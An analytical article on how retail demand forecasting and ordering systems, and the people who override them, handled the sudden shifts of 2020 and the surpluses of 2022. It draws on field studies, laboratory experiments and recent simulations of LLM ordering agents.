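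The rule was simple enough to introduce overnight because Amazon only had to sort products by broad category, not re-estimate the value of having each one in stock. *Amazon Limiting Vendor Shipments to Essentials Amid Coronavirus Pandemic* lists the six priority categories: baby products, health and household, beauty and personal care, grocery, industrial and scientific, and pet supplies. Amazon stopped new shipments of everything else, regardless of its forecasts. Beauty and personal care included appliances, so an electric shaver apparently qualified, while a laptop for someone who suddenly had to work from home did not. Amazon later adapted its inventory software to rank goods by how urgently customers needed them.

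Much of the harm fell on other businesses. Retail Dive cites data from Jungle Scout, which makes tools for Amazon sellers, suggesting that the rule could affect more than half of those sellers. They could still sell other goods if they shipped the orders themselves, but that is little help to a business that relies on Amazon's warehouses. Among the hundreds of replies to the notice, some sellers predicted bankruptcies, and one said their goods were already at sea. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Expands List of Priority Items* reports that Amazon kept the restriction in place after its planned end on 5 April, though it admitted more products, and couldn't predict when normal operations would return.

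The German drugstore chain did something similar in its ordering system, giving some product groups priority over others when warehouse or transport capacity was tight. It also had trouble with broad groups, because demand for some scarce items, such as rapid COVID-19 tests, followed a quite different pattern from demand for the rest of their group.

### What made overriding possible, and what it cost

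These interventions were possible partly because people could replace one part of the system without stopping the others. The German retailers froze their forecasts but still found the ordering software very helpful for carrying out daily store orders. Amazon could close its warehouses to some goods without rebuilding its forecasting models. If a single model had turned sales data directly into orders, people would have had no separate forecast to replace with a moving average.

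It also helped that the substitutes were simple and that some employees knew the products well enough to apply them. Stitch Fix's stylists, for example, could keep working when, in Pressman's words, "the algorithms were out of the loop".

Finally, many decisions could still be undone. The supplier described by Joel Beal could persuade a retailer to cut its huge April order because the goods hadn't arrived yet. Smith's article describes a buyer who cancelled an order for 20 to 30 times the usual quantity, which turned out to be a mistake. A long lead time makes the error larger, as the pasta example showed, but it also leaves more time to correct it if the supplier agrees.

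The overrides mainly took up skilled workers' time. At 84.51°, Kroger's analytics company, entire teams moved to reporting on what was happening. The German discount chain didn't have enough people who understood demand planning, and its logistics manager said that not every colleague or outside contractor could replace them. At some retailers, only a few employees could operate the software in exceptional situations, partly because it was so hard to use. These people could also fall ill. Jan Godsell of WMG counted the "over-dependence on human intervention" in planning among the weaknesses the pandemic had exposed.

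Checking orders one at a time takes too long for a large chain. A chain with 3,000 stores and 50 scarce products would have to check 150,000 quantities in each round of orders. At ten seconds each, this would take 417 hours, or a full working day for 52 people. Head offices could manage a few critical products this way, but for a supermarket's full range they needed coarse rules that applied to many products at once.

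Manual fixes also left poor records. The German retailers couldn't fully reconstruct the extreme situations afterwards, because staff had mostly resolved them case by case without recording what they did in the databases. The gaps make it harder to train a better system on the episode or to find out which overrides worked.

Over the next two years the German retailers turned some of these emergency measures into permanent functions. By early 2022, the hypermarket chain had prepared settings for critical products in different crisis scenarios. Because it employed many data scientists and programmers, the largest retailer had been able to develop software that automatically cut store orders during shortages. The retailers also planned to keep limiting store managers' powers whenever goods or capacity ran short.

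They were less willing to pay for spare capacity. None wanted to keep extra staff permanently, and the two largest refused to expand warehouse space or raise stocks because of the cost. A manager at one of the two said it could handle swings in demand of up to 20% fairly smoothly, but that larger swings still required special, more expensive measures.

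## Did human overrides make things better?

Most research on overrides comes from ordinary trading, but *Algorithm aversion during disruptions* (Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) measured them during 2020. It found that purchasing managers at one distribution centre of a European online grocer would have kept more products available if they had left the ordering software alone. Studies from calmer periods had more mixed results. People improved decisions when they had relevant information that the software lacked, and often did harm when they were only reacting to the same sales figures.

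### An online grocer in 2020

The grocer's software used an order-up-to rule, with a buffer based on the standard deviation of past forecast errors. Managers found it hard to change the forecasts or the stock counts, so when they disagreed with an order, they generally changed the buffer. Wang and colleagues took the daily records of 28 products for 2020 and simulated what would have happened if nobody had changed the buffer. They did the same for 17 kinds of fruit and vegetables in the year to September 2019.

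In 2020, following the software would have raised availability (the share of days on which a product didn't run out) by 10.6%. The paper's figures imply a rise from about 84% to about 93%. In the earlier year, the gain was only about three percentage points, and a test across all the methods found no significant difference.

The managers raised the buffers by more than the forecast errors justified. On average they held about 2.3 more days of sales in stock than the software would have, though this difference isn't significant in every test. Even so, they ran out more often, and the paper doesn't trace how this happened. Much of the extra stock was probably in the wrong products or arrived on the wrong days, as in the pasta example, where the big orders came after the panic.

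The simulation overstates the software's performance, however. Wang and colleagues had to use recorded sales as demand. If the warehouse sold out at 150 packets on a day when customers wanted 300, software that had 160 in stock counts as having stayed available, although it would have run out too. The simulation also assumes that suppliers would have delivered the same fraction of any order, even a larger one that they may not have had the goods to fill. And the researchers had to infer what the software recommended, partly from an interview and partly from how closely its presumed rule matched the actual orders. The managers may well have done worse than the software, but the true gap could be much smaller than nine points.

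The software could also have done better. It apparently gave equal weight to each of the last 30 days' errors, so its buffer responded slowly to sudden changes. Wang and colleagues tried exponential smoothing on the squared errors instead, which would have raised availability to about 97%. Suppose forecast errors usually have a standard deviation of 20 packets, and one day the forecast is 200 too low. With equal weights over 30 days, the estimated standard deviation rises to about 41 and stays there until the bad day drops out of the window. With exponential smoothing that gives the latest squared error a weight of 0.5, the estimate jumps to about 142 but falls to 32 after five ordinary days. So the managers were right that the buffers needed to grow, but a simple formula would have set the size and duration of the increase better than they did.

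Wang and colleagues suggest that staff were too busy in 2020 to check whether the software still suited the situation, and that its developers were too busy to explain or update it. They offer this as a theory for others to test.

### When people knew more than the software

The best-controlled comparison is a randomised experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran at an American seller of replacement car parts. George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer, describes it in *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The company's algorithm picked out poorly selling parts to remove from the shelves, but staff buyers overrode more than half of these choices. For 12 months, a random selection of stores ignored the overrides while others followed them. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

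The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The algorithm did better only on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to use, but the buyers could get information from the original manufacturers, whom they talked to all the time. Those manufacturers learn early which parts are selling because they supply the dealers who repair cars under warranty.

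The experiment didn't involve a sudden shock, and the buyers were choosing which products to keep rather than how many to order. It is still relevant because after a regime change an old product's sales history is no longer a good guide, which makes it a little like a new product. But somebody already knew how the new car parts were selling, while in March 2020 hardly anybody knew that about toilet paper, not even H-E-B's well-prepared managers.

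Store managers can also know things that the software ignores. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that managers moved orders to quieter days because of the handling work, which the software ignored. The paper also tested a rule that learned from the managers' changes. It outperformed the managers, spreading the work more evenly with about the same amount of stock. The rule drew on an old theory in management research that managers' decisions are sensible on average but inconsistent from day to day. A rule fitted to many decisions keeps the sensible part and drops the inconsistency. This works for knowledge that applies every week, such as knowing that Saturdays are busy. A rule can't learn much from an override that somebody made once, in a situation that had never occurred before.

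The benefit also depends on who makes the changes and what they sell. Berendes, Hammerschmidt and colleagues studied 341 stores of a large European retailer, where people could adjust the frequency and pattern of deliveries scheduled by software. Frequent deliveries help keep shelves full but cost more, so resilience comes at the expense of efficiency. Human adjustments could make this trade-off worse, but they eased it when the organisation was very experienced and its products were highly differentiated. Plausibly, when the range is varied, experienced staff know more that isn't in the data.

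The direction of an override also matters. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined how planners in supply-chain companies changed computer forecasts. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve its accuracy than lowering it, and was more often a move in the wrong direction, such as from 100 to 120 when sales turned out to be 90. The researchers saw this as a sign of general optimism. In the spring of 2020, sellers of staples first needed to raise their forecasts, the kind of change that was less likely to help in the study, but they had much better evidence for it than a planner's usual hope that sales will grow.

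### How a stockout can lead to a smaller order

Downward changes are not always well informed either. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* finds that staff were more likely to order less than the software proposed if the product had recently run out, although an empty shelf is normally a reason to order more. The study attributes this to censorship bias, the tendency to treat sales as demand even when the shelf was empty for part of the time.

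Suppose a shop has 20 lasagnes to last until the next delivery, and 32 customers want one. The lasagnes sell out less than two-thirds of the way through that period, so the sales record shows 20. The software estimates demand at 32 from the rate of sales while stock lasted, and proposes ordering that many. The employee who reviews the proposal sees past sales of 20, worries that a dozen lasagnes will spoil, and orders 22.

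Thirty customers then come for a lasagne, and eight leave without one. The store records 22 sales, close to what the employee expected and well below what the software proposed. The cut therefore looks like good judgement, and the employee is likely to make it again. The mistake can't be seen in the sales figures because they don't include the customers who left.

The evidence comes from 20,787 ordering decisions on packaged meat and ready meals in three shops. Staff cut 21% of the software's proposals for products that had run out in the previous week, and 15% of the others. After allowing for differences between products, shops and weeks, a stockout raised the rate of cuts by an estimated 1.9 percentage points. That is substantial compared with the overall rate of 8.6%, which is lower than the other two rates because it also counts days when the software proposed no order. Staff reacted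 more strongly to proposals that were large compared with recent orders, which the study calls anchoring bias. The two biases often coincide. In the example, the proposal of 32 is far above recent sales and probably also far above the last order.

Cuts made after a stockout were followed by another stockout with a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for other cuts. By the coefficients of the study's own model, about 70% of this gap arises because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again whatever the staff do, perhaps because it is popular or the shop keeps too little of it. The rest is statistically significant and fits the explanation of censorship bias, but the study treats the whole gap as evidence that the bias has severe consequences.

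A more practical test used data from two other shops of the same chain a year later. Staff there made 842 cuts, of which 154 (18%) preceded a stockout. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the software had blocked certain kinds of cut. A "small" cut is one below the average of eight units. The last column accounts for the profit margin on these products, which was 4.14 times the estimated holding cost.

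| Cuts blocked | Number | Preceded a stockout | Extra profit | Extra holding cost | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 549 | 111 (20%) | 0.60% | 4.10% | 0.6 |
| Large cuts | 293 | 43 (15%) | 1.34% | 3.58% | 1.5 |
| Cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | 1.05% | 1.02% | 4.3 |

The idea of blocking small changes came from research that found small adjustments tend to make forecasts less accurate. In these shops, blocking them would have prevented 72% of the stockouts that followed a cut, but it would also have blocked so many harmless cuts that the extra stock would have cost more than it earned. The size of a change was a poor guide to whether the employee had relevant information. Blocking cuts after a stockout worked much better because it targeted cases where employees probably lacked information about lost sales. Even so, 60% of the cuts it would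 have blocked had done no harm. The calculation ignores customers who would have bought a similar product instead, so it may overstate the benefit.

The researchers chose weeks without major holidays or promotions to avoid abnormal sales, so the study doesn't show how staff behave in a panic. In March 2020 the empty shelves were obvious, and the German store managers who tried to order noodles by the pallet made the opposite mistake. Censorship bias is probably a greater danger for products that run out without anyone noticing. It could also affect a planner at head office who never saw the shelf and reads the sales figures weeks later.

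### How well people judge change

To override a forecast at the right moment, a person has to decide whether a surprising figure is noise or a sign of change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested this with balls that a computer drew from two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. The computer started with the red urn, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to the blue one. The 40 subjects in the first experiment knew what was in both urns and how likely a switch was. After each of ten balls, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

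The right answer depends heavily on this background information. Suppose the first ball is blue. If each urn is only 60% its own colour and the chance of a switch is 2%, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a switch as

(0.02 × 0.6)/(0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) = 0.03

If each urn is 90% its own colour and the chance of a switch is 20%, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

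So the same blue ball is almost certainly noise in the first setting and probably a sign of change in the second.

Subjects adjusted for this difference, but far too little. Massey and Wu call the error system neglect, because people focus on the signal and neglect the system that produced it. As a result, people overreact relatively more where change is rare and signals are noisy, and underreact relatively more where change is common and signals are clear. In the first experiment, subjects moved their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 settings, and the shortfall was largest where change was most likely and the signals were clearest. In that setting, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points, but subjects raised it by about 12. Practice helped mainly in the first few rounds.

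The pattern persisted in a second experiment, with 32 subjects, that used sequences whose right answer was nearly the same in every setting. Random errors in the subjects' answers are therefore unlikely to have caused it.

In the third experiment, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy setting, they did so when the true probability of a switch was on average 0.11. In the most unstable and precise setting, they waited until it was 0.90. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they would have by following Bayes' rule. People may therefore adjust an estimate too little but change a yes-or-no decision too readily. If this holds outside the laboratory, a manager might raise a forecast too little but switch the forecasting system off too quickly.

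Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, used a task closer to retail. Subjects saw a series of demand figures and forecast the next one. Each figure combined a lasting shift in the level of demand, of typical size c, with temporary noise of typical size n. The best forecast uses exponential smoothing, with the weight on the latest error set to

a = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

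If the level never shifts, c is 0 and the best weight is 0, because every error is noise. If c is 40 and n is 10, W is 16 and the best weight is 0.94, because nearly every large error reflects a lasting shift. These were two of the experiment's six combinations of c and n, with 43 subjects each. People used a weight of 0.39 when the best was 0, and 0.70 when the best was 0.94.

Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 packets of pasta and sells 140. In the stable setting, the forecast should stay at 100, but these subjects would have raised it to about 116. In the unstable setting, it should rise to about 138, but they would have raised it only to 128.

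The result held up when Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated the two conditions online with 274 students at two universities (*Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*). The weights at the two universities were 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable setting, and 0.79 at both in the unstable one. The students did slightly better than people in the original experiment but made the same two errors.

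Ordinary grocery sales are closer to the stable setting, so planners probably overreact to chance variation. This would help explain why small forecast adjustments tend to do harm. Kremer and colleagues also found that misjudgement did more harm in stable settings than in unstable ones. A planner who constantly adjusts forecasts may therefore do most of the damage in quiet periods, when the software's forecasts need the least correction.

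The experiments are harder to apply to March 2020. A tripling of pasta sales was a clear signal in an unstable situation, where system neglect should make people relatively slow to react. Khern-am-nuai's remark that most retailers did too little, too late fits this prediction, but the truckloads of toilet paper in Germany and the inflated buffers at the online grocer don't. One explanation is that the clear changes in the laboratory lasted, so a strong reaction was correct, while the same reaction to a two-week panic leaves a surplus. Laboratory subjects also didn't face empty shelves, angry customers or outside news.

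### Which decisions to leave to people

Together, the field studies suggest that human judgement adds information when it draws on something outside the sales record, such as a supplier's early figures, the work of unpacking a delivery or a government announcement. It mostly adds error when the person is reinterpreting numbers the software has already used, particularly after a stockout or a single unusual day.

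By this standard, the overrides of 2020 differed in quality even within the same company. A planner who marked the zeros from closed shops as invalid supplied a fact that the model lacked. Amazon's managers set a priority when they put household staples first. But employees who decided how many pallets of noodles to order, or how far to raise a buffer, could see that more stock was needed but had no special knowledge of how much. The clearest mistakes occurred in these decisions about quantity. This ranking is an inference, since no study has compared these kinds of override directly.

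This suggests dividing the work so that people supply the missing information and software calculates the quantities. George Mason University describes one version for the car-parts company in which buyers would choose the products and the algorithm would allocate stock among stores.

Fildes, Kolassa and Ma raise a similar possibility for forecasts, since the pandemic could change the level of sales while leaving the seasonal pattern intact. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 packets of pasta on an average day and 130 on a Saturday. If a planner believes the average has risen to 250, they could enter that figure, and the model would then forecast 325 for Saturday. Replacing the whole forecast by hand would discard the Saturday pattern, which may still be valid, and they warn that abandoning all models too early is "surely dangerous". They mention a 2021 case study by Alexandrov and colleagues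 that successfully combined a model with executives' judgement. But as of September 2021 they knew of no new method for doing this that had come out of the pandemic, and they thought the weights people give to models and to their own judgement were probably far from optimal.

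## How can a system tell a passing shock from a lasting change?

A planner who raises the average for pasta from 100 packets a day to 250 also has to judge how long the new figure will hold. Fildes and colleagues sort pandemic sales figures into three groups by how useful they are for predicting future sales. The first group is uninformative, such as the zeros from an empty shelf and the panic purchases that emptied it. The second group records real sales that are unlikely to recur, such as the enormous sales of olive oil during promotions early in the pandemic. The third group may represent a "new normal". For example, demand for face masks and hand sanitiser and its response to promotions both changed abruptly. In September 2021 the researchers expected some of this extra demand to last for years, even if vaccination reduced it.

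In the first days, a passing shock and a lasting change look much the same in sales data. It helps to know whether customers are using more of a product or only storing more. A household with six bottles of olive oil will skip its next few purchases, while people who wear masks every day have to keep buying them. But even a lasting increase in use can cause only a brief rise in sales if the product is durable. Fildes and colleagues mention an unprecedented break in demand for cat litter boxes too. If new cat owners were the reason, they would have needed one box each but would go on buying litter for years, so the same cause would be a passing shock for boxes and a lasting change for litter.

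### What a short memory costs

The simplest way to adapt faster is to use less history, as Instacart did when it cut its window from 30 days to a week or less. Suppose pasta sales average 100 packets a day, with random variation of 20, and then jump by 200. Three days later, a 30-day average covers 27 old days and three new ones:

(27 × 100 + 3 × 300)/30 = 120

Suppose average daily demand jumps from 100 units to 300 and stays there. After three days at the new level, a 30-day average is 180 units too low, a 7-day average is about 114 too low, and a 3-day average has caught up. But shorter averages are noisier. If daily demand varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 units, the standard deviation of an n-day average is 20/√n.

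| Average over | Forecast after three days | Error if demand stays at 300 | Error if demand is back at 100 when the goods arrive | Random variation in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 | 180 too low | 20 too high | 3.7 |
| 7 days | 186 | 114 too low | 86 too high | 7.6 |
| 3 days | 300 | 0 | 200 too high | 11.5 |

The order-up-to level multiplies the noise in the average. If that level covers three weeks of sales, chance alone typically moves it by about 240 packets with the 3-day average and 77 with the 30-day average, even in a quiet month. A 3-day average taken on a Wednesday evening also includes no Saturday, so the system can't allow for the weekend.

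The more serious problem is that after three days of panic, the 3-day average covers only panic days, so the system treats panic demand as normal. This does limited damage when the lead time is a day or two, since the forecast falls back within three days of the panic ending. But if supplies take three weeks to arrive, the shop may receive enough for 300 customers a day when only 100 are coming.

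A long averaging window causes errors later. After a two-week panic, the 30-day average is 93 packets too high, and it stays there for another 16 days, until the first panic days drop out of the window. No window length gives the correct forecast in both columns of the table, because the correct forecast depends on what happens after the third day.

### How sure does a buyer need to be?

A system can wait to see whether an anomaly lasts. Adulyasak and colleagues suggest treating anomalies that persist or recur as evidence that demand has really changed and that the model needs retraining. This is a sensible way to decide when to retrain, but a retailer may have to place its next order before it can tell whether the anomaly will persist.

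Suppose a retailer is considering one extra unit, which will sell only if the higher demand lasts until the goods arrive. Let q be the chance that it does, p the margin on a unit sold and h the cost of a unit left over. The expected gain from buying is

q × p − (1 − q) × h

Buying an extra unit is profitable on average if q, the chance of selling it, is greater than h/(p + h), where p is the margin and h is the cost of a leftover. This threshold is 1 minus the critical fractile. If the margin is 4 and a leftover costs 1, the retailer should buy the unit whenever the chance is above 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. If a leftover costs 4, the threshold rises to 0.5. At a chance of 0.3, the extra unit gains 0.5 on average when a leftover costs 1 and loses 1.6 when it costs 4.

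So waiting for certainty is often wrong. A buyer with a threshold of 0.2 who waits until the change is 90% certain will miss many purchases that would have been profitable on average. A retailer can also follow the rule and still end up with a surplus most of the time. If the chance of a lasting change is 0.25, three purchases in four go unsold, but the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 per unit.

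In the pasta example, demand is either 100 or 300, so each of the 200 extra packets has the same chance of selling. If demand might also settle at 180, the 150th packet is more likely to sell than the 250th, and the retailer should keep adding packets until the chance of selling the next one falls to the threshold.

The rule also assumes that the retailer must buy now or not at all. If the supplier delivers overnight, the retailer loses little by waiting a day and may learn whether the change will last. Nor is h always constant. One leftover sofa can go in a corner of the warehouse, but if a whole range of bulky goods stops selling at once, the retailer has to rent more space, which makes each leftover more expensive.

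Someone still has to estimate q, and three days of sales don't show what it is. But a rough guess may be enough, because the buyer only needs to know whether q is above or below the threshold. If a pack of pasta earns 90 pence when sold and loses 10 pence when left over, the threshold is 0.1, so a buyer who thinks q is roughly a third can order more without refining the estimate. With the same guess, the buyer might decide against ordering a patio set late in the summer.

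### Retraining on pandemic data

The pandemic's unusual data stay in the records for years after an order is placed. "We'd better get used to operating with bad data for a while," one director of analytics said. The managers interviewed by MIT Sloan Management Review had to decide whether to delete the pandemic months, replace them with estimates based on earlier years, or keep them and doubt the older data instead. According to the article, the answer will probably differ by sector.

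Fildes and colleagues recommend indicator variables, which are data columns set to 1 during a particular period and 0 otherwise. Suppose pasta sold 100 packets a day before the pandemic, 300 during the panic and 130 in the lockdown that followed. With one indicator for the panic and another for the lockdown, a model will estimate a base of 100, a panic effect of 200 and a lockdown effect of 30, so the panic days no longer raise the base.

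The forecaster has to set the indicators for the coming weeks. The forecast is 130 if they expect the lockdown to continue and set its indicator to 1, or 100 if they expect it to end. The method separates the periods, but the forecaster still has to judge what will last. Fildes and colleagues also mention using the number of COVID-19 cases, which they say company evidence supports. But forecasting next month's sales this way requires next month's case numbers.

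If the change is lasting, they suggest coding the indicator the other way round, with a 1 for every day before the pandemic. The new level of demand then becomes the baseline, and the indicator measures how far the old level differed from it. Once the pre-pandemic days have dropped out of the training data, forecasters can delete the indicator.

Indicators can also keep a system from crediting panic sales to a promotion. If the model estimates the effect of promotions separately for each period, the olive oil sales of March 2020 won't inflate the forecast for the next ordinary promotion. The drawback is an "explosion of predictors", as Fildes and colleagues call it. With four periods and ten types of promotion, the model must estimate 40 promotion effects, many from only a few weeks of data.

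Intercept correction is simpler. The forecaster keeps the old model and shifts its forecasts by their recent average error. If the model forecasts 100 packets for a weekday and 130 for a Saturday, but sales have lately run 50 above forecast, the corrected figures are 150 and 180. This preserves the Saturday pattern, which a 3-day average loses. The forecaster still has to choose how many days of errors to average, and using fewer days makes the correction faster but noisier. Fildes and colleagues write only that the method "may have potential" here.

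Another repair is to mix old and new data. Adulyasak and colleagues advise against discarding everything from before the pandemic, because many models need large amounts of data and much of customers' behaviour, such as buying buns with hot dogs, hadn't changed. Simply adding the new data isn't enough, because the new data include both habits that will probably last, such as ordering groceries online, and temporary ones, such as paying extreme prices for hand sanitiser.

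One procedure divides the sales history into the pre-pandemic period, the waves of panic buying and the "steady state" afterwards. Data scientists combine a random sample from the first two periods with the steady-state data, train the model and measure how well it performs. They then repeat the process with different proportions. Suppose a shop has 730 days of data from before the pandemic, 14 from the panic and 60 since. If the model trained on all of it, the 60 recent days would make up only 7% of the data. Combining them with 60 pre-pandemic days and no panic days would raise their share to half.

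Adulyasak and colleagues give no figures for how much this improves forecasts. Also, the test only shows which mixture would have worked in recent weeks, so if the steady state is temporary, the procedure will fit the model closely to conditions that are about to end.

Walmart describes software that disregards one-off events. In Retail Brew's *Walmart taps inventory management system to predict demand ahead of holidays* (2023), the technology executive Parvez Musani gives the example of a snowstorm in Arizona, an anomaly the company would probably want to exclude from its data. Walmart's *Decking the aisles with data* describes this capability as patent-pending, gives the example of a once-in-a-lifetime snowstorm in Florida, and adds that employees remain in charge of the system's recommendations.

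Walmart doesn't explain how the software decides that something is an anomaly. Snow in Florida is an easy case, since weather records show both the cause of the odd sales and how rare such a storm is. In March 2020 the cause was known too, but there was no comparable record of how long its effects would last. Deleting the data from an event is also a problem if the event happens again. The consumer goods company that turned to its hurricane models in 2020 could do so only because it had kept data from such events for separate use.

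### The surpluses of 2022

By the spring of 2022, two years after the panic buying, Target and Walmart had too much stock and Amazon had too much warehouse space. Customers had spent heavily on their homes during the pandemic, helped in 2021 by government stimulus payments, and the companies had to judge how much of that spending would last. Their statements to investors mostly point to causes other than the forecasting software.

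Target comes closest to a plain forecasting failure. Its inventory had jumped by more than 40%, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). On the *TGT Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022) in May, chief executive Brian Cornell said the company was carrying too many kitchen appliances, televisions and pieces of outdoor furniture. Managers had expected spending on such goods to slow in March, a year after the stimulus payments, but "didn't anticipate the magnitude of that shift". Finance chief Michael Fiddelke more bluntly cited "categories that we misforecast", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022).

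Target's comparable sales, which exclude recently opened stores, grew by just over 3%, in line with expectations, so a check on the company-wide forecast would have found no problem. But Target had misjudged what customers would buy. They moved from televisions to luggage, and luggage sales rose by more than 50%.

Sales of home goods were still more than 40% above those of early 2019, though higher prices may account for part of this. The change was therefore partly passing and partly lasting, since demand for particular products fell but much of the overall increase remained.

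Christina Hennington, Target's chief growth officer, told investors that the company had relied on many internal and external forecasts. She didn't say whether software or people had produced the ones that were wrong. Target deliberately took on some of the risk of forecasting errors by bringing goods in early to protect itself against disrupted deliveries. Ordering earlier makes empty shelves less likely but requires forecasting further ahead.

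Target's operating margin fell to 5.3% of sales, about 4.5 percentage points lower than a year before. Fiddelke attributed roughly three points of the fall in gross margin to clearing surplus stock and to higher freight costs, but didn't give separate figures. Target also faced the storage problem in the decision rule. Many of the unwanted goods were bulky and it had almost no spare room, so it rented temporary space and cut prices to make way for food and household staples. In June, Target (2022) announced more markdowns and said it would cancel orders. By the following February, Target (2023) reported that inventory was 3% lower than a year earlier, and about 13% lower for goods that customers can easily put off buying.

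Two years earlier, Target may have made the reverse mistake by taking a brief slump for a longer one. Christopher Horvers, an analyst on the May call, recalled that the company had written down a large amount of inventory in early 2020 and recovered the loss in the next quarter.

Walmart's surplus was smaller than the rise in its inventory. Walmart's *Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2022), also held in May 2022 because its financial year starts in February, reported that its American inventory had risen by about 33%. But inflation had raised the value of the same goods, which accounted for about half of the increase across the company. Part of the rest was restocking that Walmart wanted after the shortages of 2021. In Fortune's *Walmart says reducing inventory glut will take ‘couple quarters’* (2022), John Furner, the head of its American stores, said about a fifth of the increase was unwanted.

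That is about 6 percentage points of the 32% rise that Fortune reports, or roughly 5% of all the stock. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that 20% of Walmart's "elevated inventory" was unwanted, which could easily lead a reader to think the surplus was several times larger.

Walmart's managers had chosen to buy heavily. Its finance chief, Brett Biggs, attributed the rise in inventory to inflation and "aggressive inventory buys over the past few quarters". Executives have a reason to describe a surplus as a choice, but Walmart (2022) had told investors in February, before the trouble became public, that it was prioritising in-stock levels. Its American inventory was then up 28%.

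Biggs said that some stock had also arrived late and that this, together with the change in what people bought, led to unusually large markdowns. Unexpected markdowns reduced the American stores' gross profit by about $100 million in the quarter, but he didn't say how much of that was due to delays. Cool weather had also held back sales of clothing and patio furniture, but that shock passed when it got warmer.

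In July, Walmart (2022) warned that double-digit food inflation was leaving customers with less to spend on other goods and forcing further markdowns. According to Cloud Wars, its new finance chief said in August that Walmart had cancelled billions of dollars in orders. A forecasting model trained on past television sales would have had little chance of predicting a drop in demand caused by grocery prices.

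Amazon built too much space. Its consumer business grew by 39% in 2020, and in 24 months the company doubled a fulfilment network that had taken 25 years to build. Its total floor space rose from 272 million square feet at the end of 2019 to 525 million at the end of 2021, according to GeekWire. Those figures include data centres, which Amazon's filings don't list separately.

In April 2022, Amazon told investors that it had made "conscious decisions" not to let space limit the business and had built towards the high end of a very volatile range of forecasts (Amazon, 2022). The excess capacity contributed to about $2 billion of extra costs in one quarter, though the comparison was with an unusually efficient quarter a year earlier. By September, the consultancy MWPVL estimated that Amazon had closed or cancelled 42 American facilities and delayed 21 more (Day and Soper, *Amazon closes or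 abandons plans for dozens of warehouses*, 2022).

Amazon applied the decision rule on a very large scale. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told Bloomberg that a new warehouse took about 24 months to build, so managers had to bet on demand two years ahead. They chose to risk having empty space rather than risk turning away customers and sellers.

Amazon's annual revenue growth jumped from about 20% to 40% in May 2020 and stayed there for a year. Sales of 100 would reach 196 after two years of 40% growth, but only 144 after two years of 20% growth. A planner who correctly predicted that customers would keep shopping online could still build about a third too much capacity by assuming that the faster growth would also last.

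Whether the bet was reasonable depends partly on how much Amazon would have lost by building less, a figure it has not given. It also depends on when Amazon made the decision, and accounts differ. Fortune (2022) dates it to early in the pandemic, Day and Soper to early 2021, and Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, to both 2020 and early 2021. By early 2021 vaccination had begun, so managers had more reason to expect that shoppers would soon go out again. But Olsavsky told reporters that Amazon was short of space until the second quarter of 2021, and a half-empty warehouse, unlike an unsold patio set, can become useful as sales grow.

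Amazon and Walmart made a similar misjudgement about staff. They hired people to cover for employees off sick with the Omicron variant in the winter of 2021–22, then had too many workers when the absentees came back faster than Walmart, at least, had expected. Walmart corrected this within the quarter, mainly by not replacing people who left. A company can risk treating a shock as lasting if it can undo its response in a few weeks, but it can't do that with a building that takes two years to construct.

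None of the three companies blamed ordering software for its surplus. Managers' deliberate choices clearly explain much of what happened at Amazon and a good deal at Walmart, while the main problem at Target was a wrong forecast, and it isn't known what produced it. Late deliveries also added to Walmart's surplus, though nobody has measured by how much. Software could still have contributed. The Colorado Springs Gazette's *Walmart bets on inventory software ahead of tough holiday shopping season* dates Walmart's machine-learning system to around 2019, so it may well have been recommending stock levels while the surplus built up. An outsider would have to compare its recommendations with the orders managers actually placed to find out how much it contributed, and Walmart doesn't appear to have published either.

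## Do AI agents that place orders cope better with sudden change?

An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results. Unlike the ordering software of 2020, it can read news and reason about why sales have changed. Simulations published in 2026 show some benefit from this. A language model working with a conventional ordering rule did better than the rule alone after a single lasting shift in demand, and it detected deliveries that would never arrive. But in simulations, LLM agents also ordered too much after a warning, and the same agents could manage a supply chain cheaply in one run and very expensively in the next.

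### A language model and an ordering rule on the same test

Baek and colleagues built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems, to compare a conventional rule with a language model. In each problem, a shop sells one product for about 50 periods and places an order in every period. They invented the demand in 720 problems and used 2019 weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M in the other 600. Goods arrive immediately in some problems and after four periods in others. In the rest, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive.

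The capped order-up-to rule averages demand over all past periods, weighting each equally. The researchers tested four arrangements: the rule ordered alone, the model ordered alone, the model revised the rule's proposed order, and the model supplied a forecast from which the rule calculated the order.

The score is the shop's profit divided by the profit from selling every unit customers wanted with no leftover stock. A loss scores zero. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model.

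| Problems | Rule alone | Model alone | Model revises the order | Model supplies the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| One jump up | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| One drop | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Two changes | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
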